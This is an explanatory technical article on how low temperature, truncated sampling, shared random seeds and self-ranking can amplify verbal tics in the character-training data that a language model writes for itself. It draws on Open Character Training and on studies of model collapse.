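# How sampling and self-selection exaggerate traits in character data that a language model writes for itself

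## How a language model comes to write its own character data

Character training is the stage in which developers give a language model a personality, meaning a manner of speaking and dispositions such as curiosity, warmth or playfulness. It is part of post-training, which turns a general text predictor into a chat assistant. In *Claude's Character* (2024), an early public account of character training, Anthropic said that Claude 3 was its first model to go through this stage.

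Language models write much of the text for this stage. A developer writes down the desired traits, a model produces thousands of answers, letters or conversations in that character, and further training on those texts teaches a model to show the traits by default. Such text is called character data, or synthetic persona data. The model that writes it is often the one later trained on it, or a close relative, so a phrase the model already favours can become more common after training. The size of the increase depends on how the developers sample the text, whether they choose among several drafts, and who or what judges the drafts.

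### Probabilities, samples and training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Suppose a reply has begun with "What a". The model might give 0.40 to "great", 0.15 to "lovely" and 0.02 to "peculiar" (invented numbers), with the rest spread thinly over tens of thousands of other tokens. A small program, the sampler, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities along the way:

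$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Under plain sampling, a phrase with a probability of 10% appears in about one answer in ten. In the example, "Great" is the mode, the single most probable option, but six replies in ten would continue with another word. The sampler is separate from the model, so developers can change how they draw text without changing the model. They commonly lower a setting called temperature or cut off the least likely tokens (truncation, or top-p). Both settings make likely tokens appear more often than they would under plain sampling.

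Supervised fine-tuning goes in the opposite direction, from text to probabilities. The developer supplies finished text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make each token more probable given the tokens before it. The procedure doesn't distinguish the important parts of the text from the unimportant ones. If 600 of 1,000 training replies continue "What a" with "great", fine-tuning pulls the probability of "great" towards 0.6. Since probabilities sum to one, "lovely" and "peculiar" share the remaining probability.

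Other methods use comparisons between answers. A reward model is a network that scores an answer to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs in which a person or another model has marked the better answer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The score is only a substitute for what people want, which is why Manning's *Reward Modeling*, a textbook chapter, describes such models as "proxy objectives".

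Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate scorer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simple loss that trains the language model on the pairs themselves: it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both against a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the ideal end point of such training as

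$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, *r* is the reward that the preferences imply, β sets how closely the trained model must stay to the reference model, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. The new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward. Preference training of this sort therefore reweights what the model could already produce. An answer that was already common and earns a high reward will make up a large share of the trained model's answers.

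### One documented pipeline

The companies that use character training most have published little about it. The forum post *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* notes that outsiders do not know the exact details of Anthropic's past or present pipeline. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gave the first open recipe in November 2025, with its code, training data and models. In mid-2026, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a co-author of that paper, still called the subject largely unexplored in the public literature (*Lecture 13* of his course on post-training).

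Maiya and colleagues trained eleven personas, including a humorous, a poetic, a loving and a deliberately malevolent one, into three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each persona starts from a constitution, here a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude instead contained instructions for comparing answers ("Choose the response which is more..."). Those instructions are for a judge, whereas a model can act out a first-person list while it writes.

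The developers then collected prompts for the character to respond to. For each statement in a constitution, they wrote five prompts by hand and had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, generate 45 more, which made roughly 500 prompts per persona. They also added LIMA, an existing set of general prompts. Many of the prompts have nothing to do with personality. The remorseful persona's list, for example, includes "Explain entropy simply", presumably so that the model learns to express remorse on unrelated topics too.

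The first round of training is distillation, in which the model being trained (the student) learns behaviour from a stronger model (the teacher). The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, receives a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that contains the constitution and tells it to express the traits but never disclose them. The developers also write the opening words of its private reasoning, so that it begins by going over its traits. The teacher's answers become the preferred half of each DPO pair, and the student's answers to the same prompts, given without these instructions, become the rejected half. The training data leaves out the system prompt and the reasoning, so the student learns to express the traits without being told to. Each persona takes about 6 million tokens of this data on average.

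Up to this point the student has learned its character from text that another model wrote. In the next stage, which Maiya and colleagues call introspection, it writes the text itself. After DPO, the student gets the constitution back in its system prompt, along with a line saying that it is in a reflective mood. It then responds to ten prompts, a thousand times each. It writes, for example, a letter to an older version of itself, a diary entry that future versions will "recall", and a Wikipedia-style biography. In its biography, a Llama model with the nonchalant persona turned its own name into an acronym, "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", and listed eight guiding principles.

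Besides these 10,000 self-reflections, the student writes 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. After every turn the program swaps the roles of user and assistant, so that the model always continues as the assistant and both speakers have the same personality. The system prompt gives the two copies complete freedom in half of the conversations and invites them to reflect on themselves in the other half. The researchers chose ten turns because many shorter transcripts lacked the creativity they wanted, and longer ones were more likely to become too esoteric to follow.

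The student then goes through one pass of supervised fine-tuning on all 12,000 transcripts, about 8 million tokens. The transcripts again leave out the system prompt with the constitution, though the conversations keep a short note explaining that the other speaker is a copy. This stage is meant to teach finer details than the constitution's ten statements can cover, by letting the model make them up. Maiya and colleagues suspect that it helps the model learn "nuances and quirks" beyond the constitution, but they don't establish how. Their tests suggest that the stage makes the character harder to dislodge. Because the model makes up the details, it can also learn quirks that nobody wanted.

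Character data has since moved into earlier and larger stages of training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a generator, given a constitution and writing guidelines, to add short first-person reflections to pretraining documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and totaled about 2.7 billion, which is several hundred times the introspective data for one of the personas above but only 0.55% of the pretraining mix.

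### Where probability can pile up

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes synthetic data generation in general as a loop: a generator expands a small seed set into raw text, and curation then filters and scores it. When a model writes its own character data this way, probability can concentrate on expressions it already favours at three points: when text is sampled, when drafts are judged, and when some are chosen based on those judgements.

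Open Character Training used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 for the teacher, the student and both kinds of introspective text. These settings make likely tokens more likely and exclude the least likely ones. The 12,000 transcripts are therefore a sample from a sharpened version of the model's distribution, though the paper describes them as a sample from the distribution of possible characters for that model and persona. Repeating each prompt a thousand times doesn't correct this, because every repetition uses the same sharpened probabilities, and a larger sample only matches them more closely.

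The paper describes no step in which the student writes several drafts and someone keeps the best, or in which a model scores drafts for training. The teacher's answer is preferred simply because the teacher wrote it. A blogger who replicated the pipeline (mo, in *Open Character Training*) describes the pairs as "implicitly labeled by construction". A model acts as judge only in the evaluations, after training is over. Someone may have thrown out bad transcripts without the paper mentioning it, but the pipeline as published provides evidence only about the effects of sampling, not about self-selection.

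Anthropic's older and much vaguer account is the better example of self-selection. Claude wrote messages that a user might send, produced several responses to each with the character traits in view, and ranked its own responses by how well they fitted its character. Anthropic then trained a preference model (also called a reward model) on the rankings. Ranking is a weaker form of selection than keeping only the best response, because the other responses stay in the data, though as examples of what should score low. The account gives no sampling settings. The practice seems to continue in some form. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude uses its new constitution to make synthetic training data for future versions, including "rankings of possible responses". Anthropic has not published how much those rankings count relative to the rest of the training.

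### Trait, tic, over-representation, exaggeration

In one example, Maiya and colleagues asked the Llama model with the "flourishing" persona, a candid assistant devoted to human flourishing, how to convince a doctor that an MRI scan is unnecessary. After a short preamble, the model began its advice with "As someone who cares about your health and wellbeing".

The trait here is the disposition to show care for the user, and the opening is one of many ways to express it. The same reply also asks whether cost, discomfort or radiation is the worry, which expresses care at least as well. The opening becomes a verbal tic if the model uses it far more often than the content calls for, such as at the start of a reply about train times. In manual testing, Maiya and colleagues noticed that this model was more inclined to use such disclaimers after the introspection stage. In his lecture, Lambert similarly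 distinguishes "features", the sequences of words that a model repeats, from "behaviors", the way those sequences link together. Developers have long tried to remove unwanted features. Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, recalls that early character training involved deleting "As an AI language model..." from datasets by hand.

A phrase is over-represented if it appears more often in the character data than it would under plain sampling with the same prompts and system prompt, whether or not anyone likes the phrase. For example, if the model would use the caring opening in 10 out of 100 replies under plain sampling, and 25 out of 100 replies in the character data have it, the data over-represents the opening by a factor of 2.5.

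A trait is exaggerated when the model expresses it more often or more intensely than its developers intended. For example, a model would express care too often if it added a caring disclaimer to every reply, and too intensely if it wrote "As someone who loves you and lies awake over your health" even once.

Sampling can amplify a trait without exaggerating the character. The constitution of the remorseful persona includes the words "I constantly apologize", so an apology in every reply is on target, however much sampling has increased the share of replies that contain one. The data may also reproduce a phrase at exactly the model's own rate and still yield an exaggerated character, because the model used the phrase too much to begin with. Exaggeration is harder to establish than amplification, because the constitutions describe the intended frequency of a trait with adverbs rather than numbers.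 The poetic persona rhymes "occasionally" and the humorous one "frequently" reaches for playful analogies.

### Mode-seeking sampling, mode collapse and model collapse

Mode-seeking sampling is any method of drawing text that picks likely options more often than their probabilities warrant, such as sampling at a temperature below 1. It doesn't change the model, so a developer can recover the full variety by returning to plain sampling.

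Mode collapse is a condition of the model itself. A collapsed model's output varies little even under plain sampling, because the model puts most of its probability on a few options. mo reports a case from a variant of the replication that used reinforcement learning against a reward model. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell from 3.55 to 2.03, and the replies took on repetitive openings such as "A bold ...". This is one person's project, and the low figure comes from a single run. Mode collapse can also occur without character training. Maiya and colleagues mention, as an anecdote, that the ordinary Llama model repeatedly writes very similar haiku, often about winter and moonlight, before any of their training.

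Model collapse is degradation over repeated rounds of generating data, selecting from it and training on the result. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes two ways to run these rounds. In one, each model writes the data for a freshly initialised successor, so only the text carries over from one round to the next. In the other, a single model keeps training on its own output, so it also retains what it learned in earlier rounds.

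The literature uses these terms more loosely. Maiya and colleagues found their self-conversations far more varied in prose than their self-reflections, and credit that variety with reducing "the severity of model collapse", although their pipeline trains the model on its own text only once. By the definitions above, a loss of variety after one pass would be mode collapse. The two are easy to confuse because one can lead to the other. Mode-seeking sampling produces narrow text, fine-tuning on that text can narrow the model, and the narrowed model then writes the data for the next round.

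## What happens when a model trains on unselected samples of its own text

Suppose a model writes at temperature 1 with no truncation, then trains on all of its answers, without anyone ranking or discarding them. On average, this doesn't strengthen the model's most common phrases, even though they make up so much of the training text. However, the shares of expressions drift at random, and some rare expressions disappear. Researchers need to account for this drift before they attribute a verbal tic to low temperature or self-filtering.

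### Why the average update is zero

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one answer *y* is −log *p*_θ(*y*), where θ stands for the model's parameters. At each choice between possible continuations, the model gives each continuation a raw score (a logit) and converts the scores into probabilities. If a phrase has probability *p*, each sample that contains it raises its score by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, and each sample that contains something else lowers its score by an amount proportional to *p*.

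A phrase with a probability of 10% therefore gets an upward push of 0.9 from one sample in ten and a downward push of 0.1 from each of the other nine, and these pushes cancel exactly. At 40%, four samples in ten push up by 0.6 and six push down by 0.4, which also cancels. Common phrases are pushed up more often than rare ones but by less each time, so neither kind becomes more likely.

The same holds for whole answers and for all the parameters at once:

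$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big]=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The left-hand side is the average direction in which training moves the parameters. Sampling weights each answer by its probability, and the derivative of the logarithm divides by that same probability, so the two factors cancel. This leaves the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always one.

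In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) use this argument to show that self-training need not make a model more confident in its own wording. When they removed truncated sampling and repeated fitting from their training loop, the entropy of the model's output stayed flat for five rounds, though they ran that version with only one random seed. They also note that the argument covers only the expected update, and that finite samples and the optimiser add noise to the actual update.

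The argument also requires the text to come from the same distribution that the developer is training. Open Character Training deliberately does otherwise, because the student writes with the constitution in its prompt but trains without it. The average update therefore pulls the unprompted model towards the prompted one and reaches zero only when the two match. If the prompted model uses a caring opening in 10% of its replies, training on exact samples pulls the unprompted model towards 10% and no further.

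However, nothing in the argument implies that a phrase will return to its original frequency after that frequency changes by chance. If a sample happens to raise a phrase from 10% to 11%, the next round's text will contain it 11% of the time on average, so the average update will again be zero.

### What a finite sample loses

The simplest way to study this wandering is to replace the network with a table of expressions and their shares. In each round, a program draws *N* samples according to these shares, then sets each expression's new share to its count in the samples divided by *N*. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, worked out the consequences for a table of next-word probabilities in a fixed context.

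The expected share of each expression stays the same from round to round, because an expression with share *p* has an expected count of *Np* in a sample of *N*. But an expression that is missing from a sample by chance gets a share of zero and can't be drawn in any later round, so the number of expressions in the table can fall but never rise.

Its variety also shrinks at a predictable rate. Let *D* be the chance that two random draws from the table give different expressions. Two draws from the new table come from the same one of the *N* samples with probability 1/*N*, and then they must agree. Otherwise they come from two separate samples, which differ with the old probability *D*. So

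$$D_{\text{new}}=\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)D_{\text{old}}$$

If the rounds go on long enough, only one expression is left. Seddik and colleagues proved that each expression's probability of being the survivor equals its original share. In the earlier example, where "great" followed "What a" 40% of the time, "great" would become the only continuation in 40% of runs and vanish in the other 60%. Its average share over all runs would still be 40%, so the process is unbiased on average even though every run ends with a share of 0% or 100%.

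This takes a very long time with realistic sample sizes. With the 12,000 transcripts of Open Character Training, *D* would fall by less than 0.01% per round and take more than 8,000 rounds to halve.

Rare expressions are much more fragile. Take an expression that appears in one response in 10,000. The expected number of appearances in 12,000 samples is 1.2, but the chance that there are none is

$$(1-0.0001)^{12{,}000}\approx e^{-1.2}\approx 0.30$$

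So a single round has about a 30% chance of removing the expression from the table. In the other 70% of cases, its share averages about 1.4 in 10,000, which keeps the average across all cases unchanged. A developer who looked only at the expressions still present would see many rare ones that had become more common, even though no mechanism favoured them.

Using the recursion in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024), the chance that this expression has disappeared is about 47% after two rounds and 81% after ten. Common expressions are much less likely to disappear. An expression that occurs λ times in the original data survives *k* rounds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/*k*), so one that occurs 120 times, or in 1% of the transcripts, has less than a one in 100,000 chance of being lost within ten rounds. The number of rounds it takes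 to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original data, and Suresh and colleagues conclude that frequent words and phrases may take a very large number of rounds to forget.

But the relevant *N* can be much smaller than the dataset. Seddik and colleagues point out that when there are many contexts, each has few samples. The self-reflections in Open Character Training, for example, include only a thousand replies to each prompt. If an expression fits only one of those prompts and appears in one in 10,000 replies to it, there is about a 90% chance that none of the thousand replies contains it. Further into a text, most contexts occur only once, and a table would give the single continuation recorded for each a probability of 100%.

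Unlike the table, which treats each context as unrelated to the others, a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. It can therefore generalise, assigning a sensible probability to a phrase in a context that never occurred in training. Fine-tuning also starts from weights that already encode the phrase, while the table starts empty in every round. If the phrase is absent from the training data, training lowers its score only weakly, in proportion to its probability (here 0.0001), and the conversion from scores to probabilities never gives exactly zero.

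A network can therefore still produce an expression that its training sample lacked. But the expression may become so unlikely that it doesn't appear in the next sample either, and after many rounds it may as well be impossible. Because contexts share parameters, an expression that became common by chance in some contexts can also spread to others. The 30% is best read as the chance that a round's text contains no example of the expression, not the chance that the network can no longer produce it.

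### Tail loss in trained models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the historical demonstration of tail loss in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained each model on its predecessor's output, and the tails of the original distribution, meaning its rare content, disappeared over the rounds. They distinguished an early stage, in which the tails disappear, from a late stage, in which the model loses nearly all its variety. Their language models produced repeated phrases within ten rounds.

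*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) reports that a single small model trained on its own text got rapidly worse at predicting human-written text over ten rounds, but the experiment isn't a clean test of unselected samples. It followed an earlier method, in which the model continues passages of 128 tokens by five-way beam search. Beam search keeps the five most probable partial continuations at every step and returns the most probable complete one it finds. This is a strong form of mode-seeking, with no random draw. Some of the damage must therefore come from the search method, and the experiment does not separate it from the effect of finite samples.

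Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, 2023) reported an even more complete collapse, again with sampling that favoured likely tokens (temperature 0.8). In each round, they trained a model of about 10 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 logical expressions such as "not ( True and False )". The original expressions were all true, so a program could check the output. When each model trained only on its predecessor's text, correctness improved steadily, and every expression was correct by the sixth round. Tracking correctness alone would not have revealed the collapse, which reduced the output to a single point by the 39th round.

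All these experiments discard the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that in practice data accumulate. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size. They then trained a new model from scratch, either on the new stories alone or on the original stories plus everything the models had written since, and repeated the process.

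With replacement, the error on held-out stories rose from round to round, and it rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. The larger dataset does not explain the difference by itself, because models trained on equally large but entirely synthetic datasets still got worse, only more slowly. (TinyStories is itself the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the "original" data in this case means data from outside the loop, not human writing.)

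Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a bound for linear regression. Under replacement, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Under accumulation, the data from round *i* make up only about 1/*i* of the pool and add squared error roughly in proportion to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded however many rounds are run.

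Seddik and colleagues got a compatible result with their table. When they drew each round's data at random from the original data and all earlier rounds, only one run in a hundred was down to a single word after 500 rounds. Drawing from a fixed number of recent rounds only delayed the collapse.

Later work has qualified the reply. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that accumulation still leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that the error levels off when developers accumulate data but train on a fixed-size subset. It also cites a "robust negative result" by Dohmatob and colleagues, in which collapse persists in mixed data. Adding outside data can also have side effects, as when Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers and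 their model became underconfident.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as average error that keeps rising. But average error can stay bounded while rare items vanish. Something close to this happened in their experiment with images of faces, where accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Briesch and colleagues measured variety directly and found that fresh data slowed its decline without stopping it. Variety is the more relevant measure for character data, where the worry is the balance between expressions.

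The evidence from many rounds also does not carry over directly to a pipeline that trains on its own text once. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined single rounds at large scale. Rephrased web text mixed with natural text caused no visible degradation, but synthetic text in the style of a textbook produced patterns like those of model collapse. The effect evidently depends on the kind of text, and character data differs from both kinds tested.

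### How chance favourites become habits

The zero average depends on random changes going in a new direction each round. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found a common software setting under which they go in the same direction every round.

Computers produce random numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Liu and Han generated text with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and picks the token with the largest result. Over many independent draws, this method picks each token in proportion to its probability. But when a developer sends vLLM a batch of prompts with a single seed, every prompt gets the same random numbers at the same step. A token with a very small number at step 14 then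 tends to be picked at step 14 in hundreds of unrelated texts. In one batch of 800, vLLM picked the token "in" 262 times at that step, compared with about five times expected from its frequency at other steps.

For a token with probability *p* and random number *x*, Liu and Han give the chance of winning as

$$w_x(p)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x(1-p)}{p}\right)$$

The token's chance of winning equals *p* when averaged over all values of *x*, but it can be far from *p* for a particular *x*. About one draw in twenty is 0.05 or smaller. At *x* = 0.05, a token with a probability of 5% wins in about 39% of the texts. Suppose fine-tuning on those texts raises its probability to 10%. If the next round uses a new seed, the token will appear in 10% of texts on average. If the next round reuses the old seed, *x* is again 0.05 and the token wins in about 64% of them. Fine-tuning on that batch raises the token's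 probability further, as does each later round that reuses the seed.

To test this, Liu and Han had a model continue 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, kept 2,100 of the results after a basic quality filter, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. They did this for three rounds at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.95, so the samples were close to exact but not quite. As a measure of variety they took the number of distinct four-word sequences divided by the total number. They compared four ways of setting the seed, with these results for two models, from the first batch to the third round of training:

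| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole batch, replayed every round | 0.98 → 0.15 | 0.98 → 0.05 |
| One for the whole batch, new every round | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| One per prompt, replayed every round | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| One per prompt, new every round | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

The rapid loss appeared only when the batch shared its random numbers and every round reused them. In the replayed StableLM-2-1.6B run, the meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts at the start, then in 16, then in 577, and finally in all 800. One set of random numbers happened to produce the phrase, which the model did not initially favour, and training then made it more common.

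By then the model had learned the phrase, so the sampler was no longer the only cause. When Liu and Han gave each prompt its own seed again, 46% of the trained model's texts still contained the phrase that had appeared in every text before. Correcting the seed at that point would have removed only about half of the problem.

Changing the shared seed in each round removes the systematic push but leaves unusually large random changes. In Liu and Han's simplified model, the share of a rare token then varies about a thousand times as much per round as it would with 2,100 independent samples, so the batch behaves like a sample of about two in the table above. In one such run, StableLM-3B was using "British Army Chief General" in nearly 15% of its texts by the eighth round.

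Shared seeds may affect some of the published evidence on model collapse. Liu and Han examined the code and data behind a study of accumulation by Kazdan and colleagues, and found that the code sent batches of identical prompts with a shared seed. In one round's released data, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han don't claim to know how much this changed the study's results. Most conditions in their own experiments rest on a single run, and the models have only 1 to 4 billion parameters. Their measure, the share of distinct sequences, also misses some failures. Three of the eight models they trained became incoherent even with separate seeds, while this share stayed close to one.

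The rapid loss did not appear at a temperature of 0.7, which Open Character Training used. Liu and Han suggest that a lower temperature leaves fewer tokens with a middling probability in many different contexts, and those are the tokens whose selection a shared draw can change. Over six rounds, runs with a replayed seed stayed close to runs with independent seeds, and both lost variety slowly. With independent seeds, StableLM-2-1.6B fell from 0.99 to 0.92 in six rounds at a temperature of 0.7, but stayed at 0.999 through five rounds at a temperature of 1.

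## How low temperature and truncated sampling favour the likeliest wording

In Liu and Han's runs at a temperature of 0.7, the text slowly lost variety even when every prompt had its own random numbers. A temperature below 1 changes the probabilities from which the sampler draws, so the training text no longer matches the model's own distribution and the average update is no longer zero. Each round pushes the model further towards the wording that is already most likely in its context.

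### What temperature does to the odds

At temperature *T*, the sampler replaces the probability *p*ᵢ of each option with

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

The denominator is the same for every option, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\frac{p_i^{(T)}}{p_j^{(T)}}=\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{1/T}$$

Sampling at temperature *T* raises the odds between any two options to the power 1/*T*. At *T* = 0.7, that power is about 1.43. Suppose a reply can begin in two ways, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and sampling at 0.7 changes them to 1.5^1.43, or about 1.78 to 1. The first opening then appears in about 64% of the replies in the training text.

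If fine-tuning reproduces those shares exactly, the next round starts from odds of 1.78 and raises them to the power 1.43. After *k* rounds at the same temperature, the odds are the original odds raised to the power 1/*T*^*k*. For the 60/40 split, this gives 64% after one round, 70% after two and 77% after three. The share rises by more each round at first because each round starts from odds that the previous round widened.

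Sampling from the finished model at a low temperature sharpens the distribution again. If a model exactly learned text drawn at temperature 0.7 and then answered users at 0.7, it would write like the original model at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

The closest measurement of this multiplication comes from programming. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write solutions to about 10,000 programming problems, then trained each model on its own solutions without checking them. In one series of runs without truncation, they varied the temperature used to generate the training text between 0.5 and 2, and the temperature used in the final test between 0.6 and 1.5. A curve based only on the product of the two temperatures explained 75% of the variation in how many test problems the model solved. With truncation, the product predicted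 the results less closely.

The share of problems solved is only indirect evidence about wording. Zhang and colleagues also found no collapse in variety. For their largest standard chat model, the chance of at least one correct solution in five attempts rose by 18 percentage points, while the chance of a correct solution in a single attempt rose by 13. This result doesn't test low temperature, because the best truncated setting in their series drew the training text at a temperature of 2, which spreads probability more evenly across possible words.

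### When a phrase gains and when it loses

Low temperature can raise a phrase's probability even when it starts below 50%. If one opening has a probability of 20% and eighty others have 1% each, the first is 20 times as likely as any single alternative. At a temperature of 0.7, that ratio becomes 20^1.43, or about 72, so the first opening's share rises to 72/(72 + 80), or 47%. A second round that starts from this new distribution raises it to 85%. If a single alternative held the entire 80% instead, the first opening would fall to 12% in the first round.

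The general condition follows from the temperature formula. Dividing an option's new share by its old one gives

$$\frac{p_i^{(T)}}{p_i}=\frac{p_i^{1/T-1}}{\sum_j p_j\,p_j^{1/T-1}}$$

The denominator is an average over all options, weighted by their probabilities. An option gains probability if its numerator is above that average. The likeliest option always gains unless all the available options are equally likely. The second likeliest can also gain if much rarer options hold enough of the remaining probability, but it loses once those options are gone.

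These are the shares for several starting points, if every round samples at 0.7 and the model learns the result exactly:

| The phrase and its alternatives | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% against one alternative at 40% | 60% | 64% | 70% | 77% |
| 20% against eighty at 1% each | 20% | 47% | 85% | 99% |
| 20% against one at 30% and fifty at 1% each | 20% | 29% | 29% | 23% |
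| 20% against one at 80% | 20% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| 10% against one at 90% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |

The last row suggests that low temperature may not explain verbal tics in general. A tic that appears in 10% of replies is very noticeable, but if the model uses the same plain wording in the other 90%, low temperature removes the tic. Over several rounds, low temperature amplifies a tic only where it is already the most likely choice in its context.

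An in-character prompt can make a trait's wording the likeliest one. Suppose a model opens with "As someone who cares about your health and wellbeing" in 10% of its ordinary replies and with one plain wording in the other 90%. With a caring constitution in the system prompt, it might use the caring opening 60% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises this to 64%. The developer then removes the constitution and trains the model on the text, which moves the unprompted model from 10% towards 64%. The prompt accounts for 50 points of that 54-point gap and the temperature for four, and only the four count as over-representation. If the constitution had raised the opening to only 30%, the temperature would have reduced it to 23%.

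A second round with the constitution back in the prompt could have a much larger effect. In this example, the constitution multiplied the odds of the caring opening by 13.5. If it did so again, starting from 64%, the opening would appear in about 99% of the new text. Sampling the second round at a temperature of 1 would still give 96%, so most of the increase would come from applying the prompt twice.

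Low temperature can also change where a tic appears without changing its total much. If one prompt in ten is about health, and the caring opening appears in 60% of replies to those prompts and 4.4% of other replies, it appears in 10% of replies overall. After one round at temperature 0.7, the two shares are 64% and 1.2%, and the total has dropped to 7.5%. If the rounds continue and the model keeps the two kinds of prompt separate, the opening eventually appears in every reply about health and nowhere else, which brings the total back to 10%. A developer who counted the phrase only across the whole dataset would miss this change.

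### Tokens and whole responses

These examples treat each opening as a single choice, but a sampler applies temperature to one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that this is the same as sharpening the probabilities of whole responses. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a short proof of the difference. If *p*(*y*) is the model's probability for a complete response *y*, then sampling token by token at temperature *T* produces that response with probability

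$$r(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t(y_{<t})},\qquad Z_t(y_{<t})=\sum_v p(v\mid y_{<t})^{1/T}$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token *v*. Sharpening whole responses would divide all of them by one common constant. Token-by-token sampling divides each response by its own series of factors, one for every step. When *T* is below 1, a factor is small if the model is unsure of the next token at that step, and dividing by a small number gives a larger result. So responses that pass through uncertain steps get more probability than they would if the sampler sharpened whole responses.

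Ordinary temperature and whole-response sharpening can move a stock phrase in opposite directions. Suppose a model begins 40% of its replies with "Great question" and the other 60% with "What a" followed by one of ten equally likely adjectives, so that each of those ten openings has a probability of 6%. Sharpening complete openings at a temperature of 0.7 would raise "Great question" from 40% to 60%. Ordinary temperature at the same setting would lower it to 36%, because it sharpens the choice between "Great" at 40% and "What" at 60% before the adjective is chosen. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a similar two-token example at a temperature of 0.5, in which responses that begin with the more uncertain token receive 0.308 of the probability under ordinary temperature and 0.213 under whole-response sharpening.

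The same point limits the example of the eighty alternatives, because the stock opening rises from 20% to 47% only if the alternatives all begin with different tokens. If all eighty began with "I", the sampler would first choose between the stock opening at 20% and "I" at 80%, and the stock opening would drop to 12%. When several variants of a tic share the same first words, their probabilities are added together at the first token. Low temperature can then favour the whole group, and at later tokens it favours the most common variant within it.

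Even at low temperature, a model almost never writes its single most probable long response. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands on heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but the expected number of heads is 60. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises the expected number to 64, and three rounds of exact training on such samples would raise it to 77. Similarly, low temperature somewhat increases the share of likely choices throughout a long response, but some less likely ones almost always remain.

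### What truncation adds

Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens altogether. The sampler sorts the tokens from most to least probable and keeps them in that order until their probabilities add up to at least *p*. It then divides each remaining probability by their total so that they sum to one again. With a top-p of 0.95, it removes at most 5% of the probability at each step.

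Developers have good reason to do this, because some of a model's probability always goes to tokens that make no sense in context. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, supposes that such tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step. A text of 500 tokens would then almost certainly contain at least one, and the model would have to continue from the mistake.

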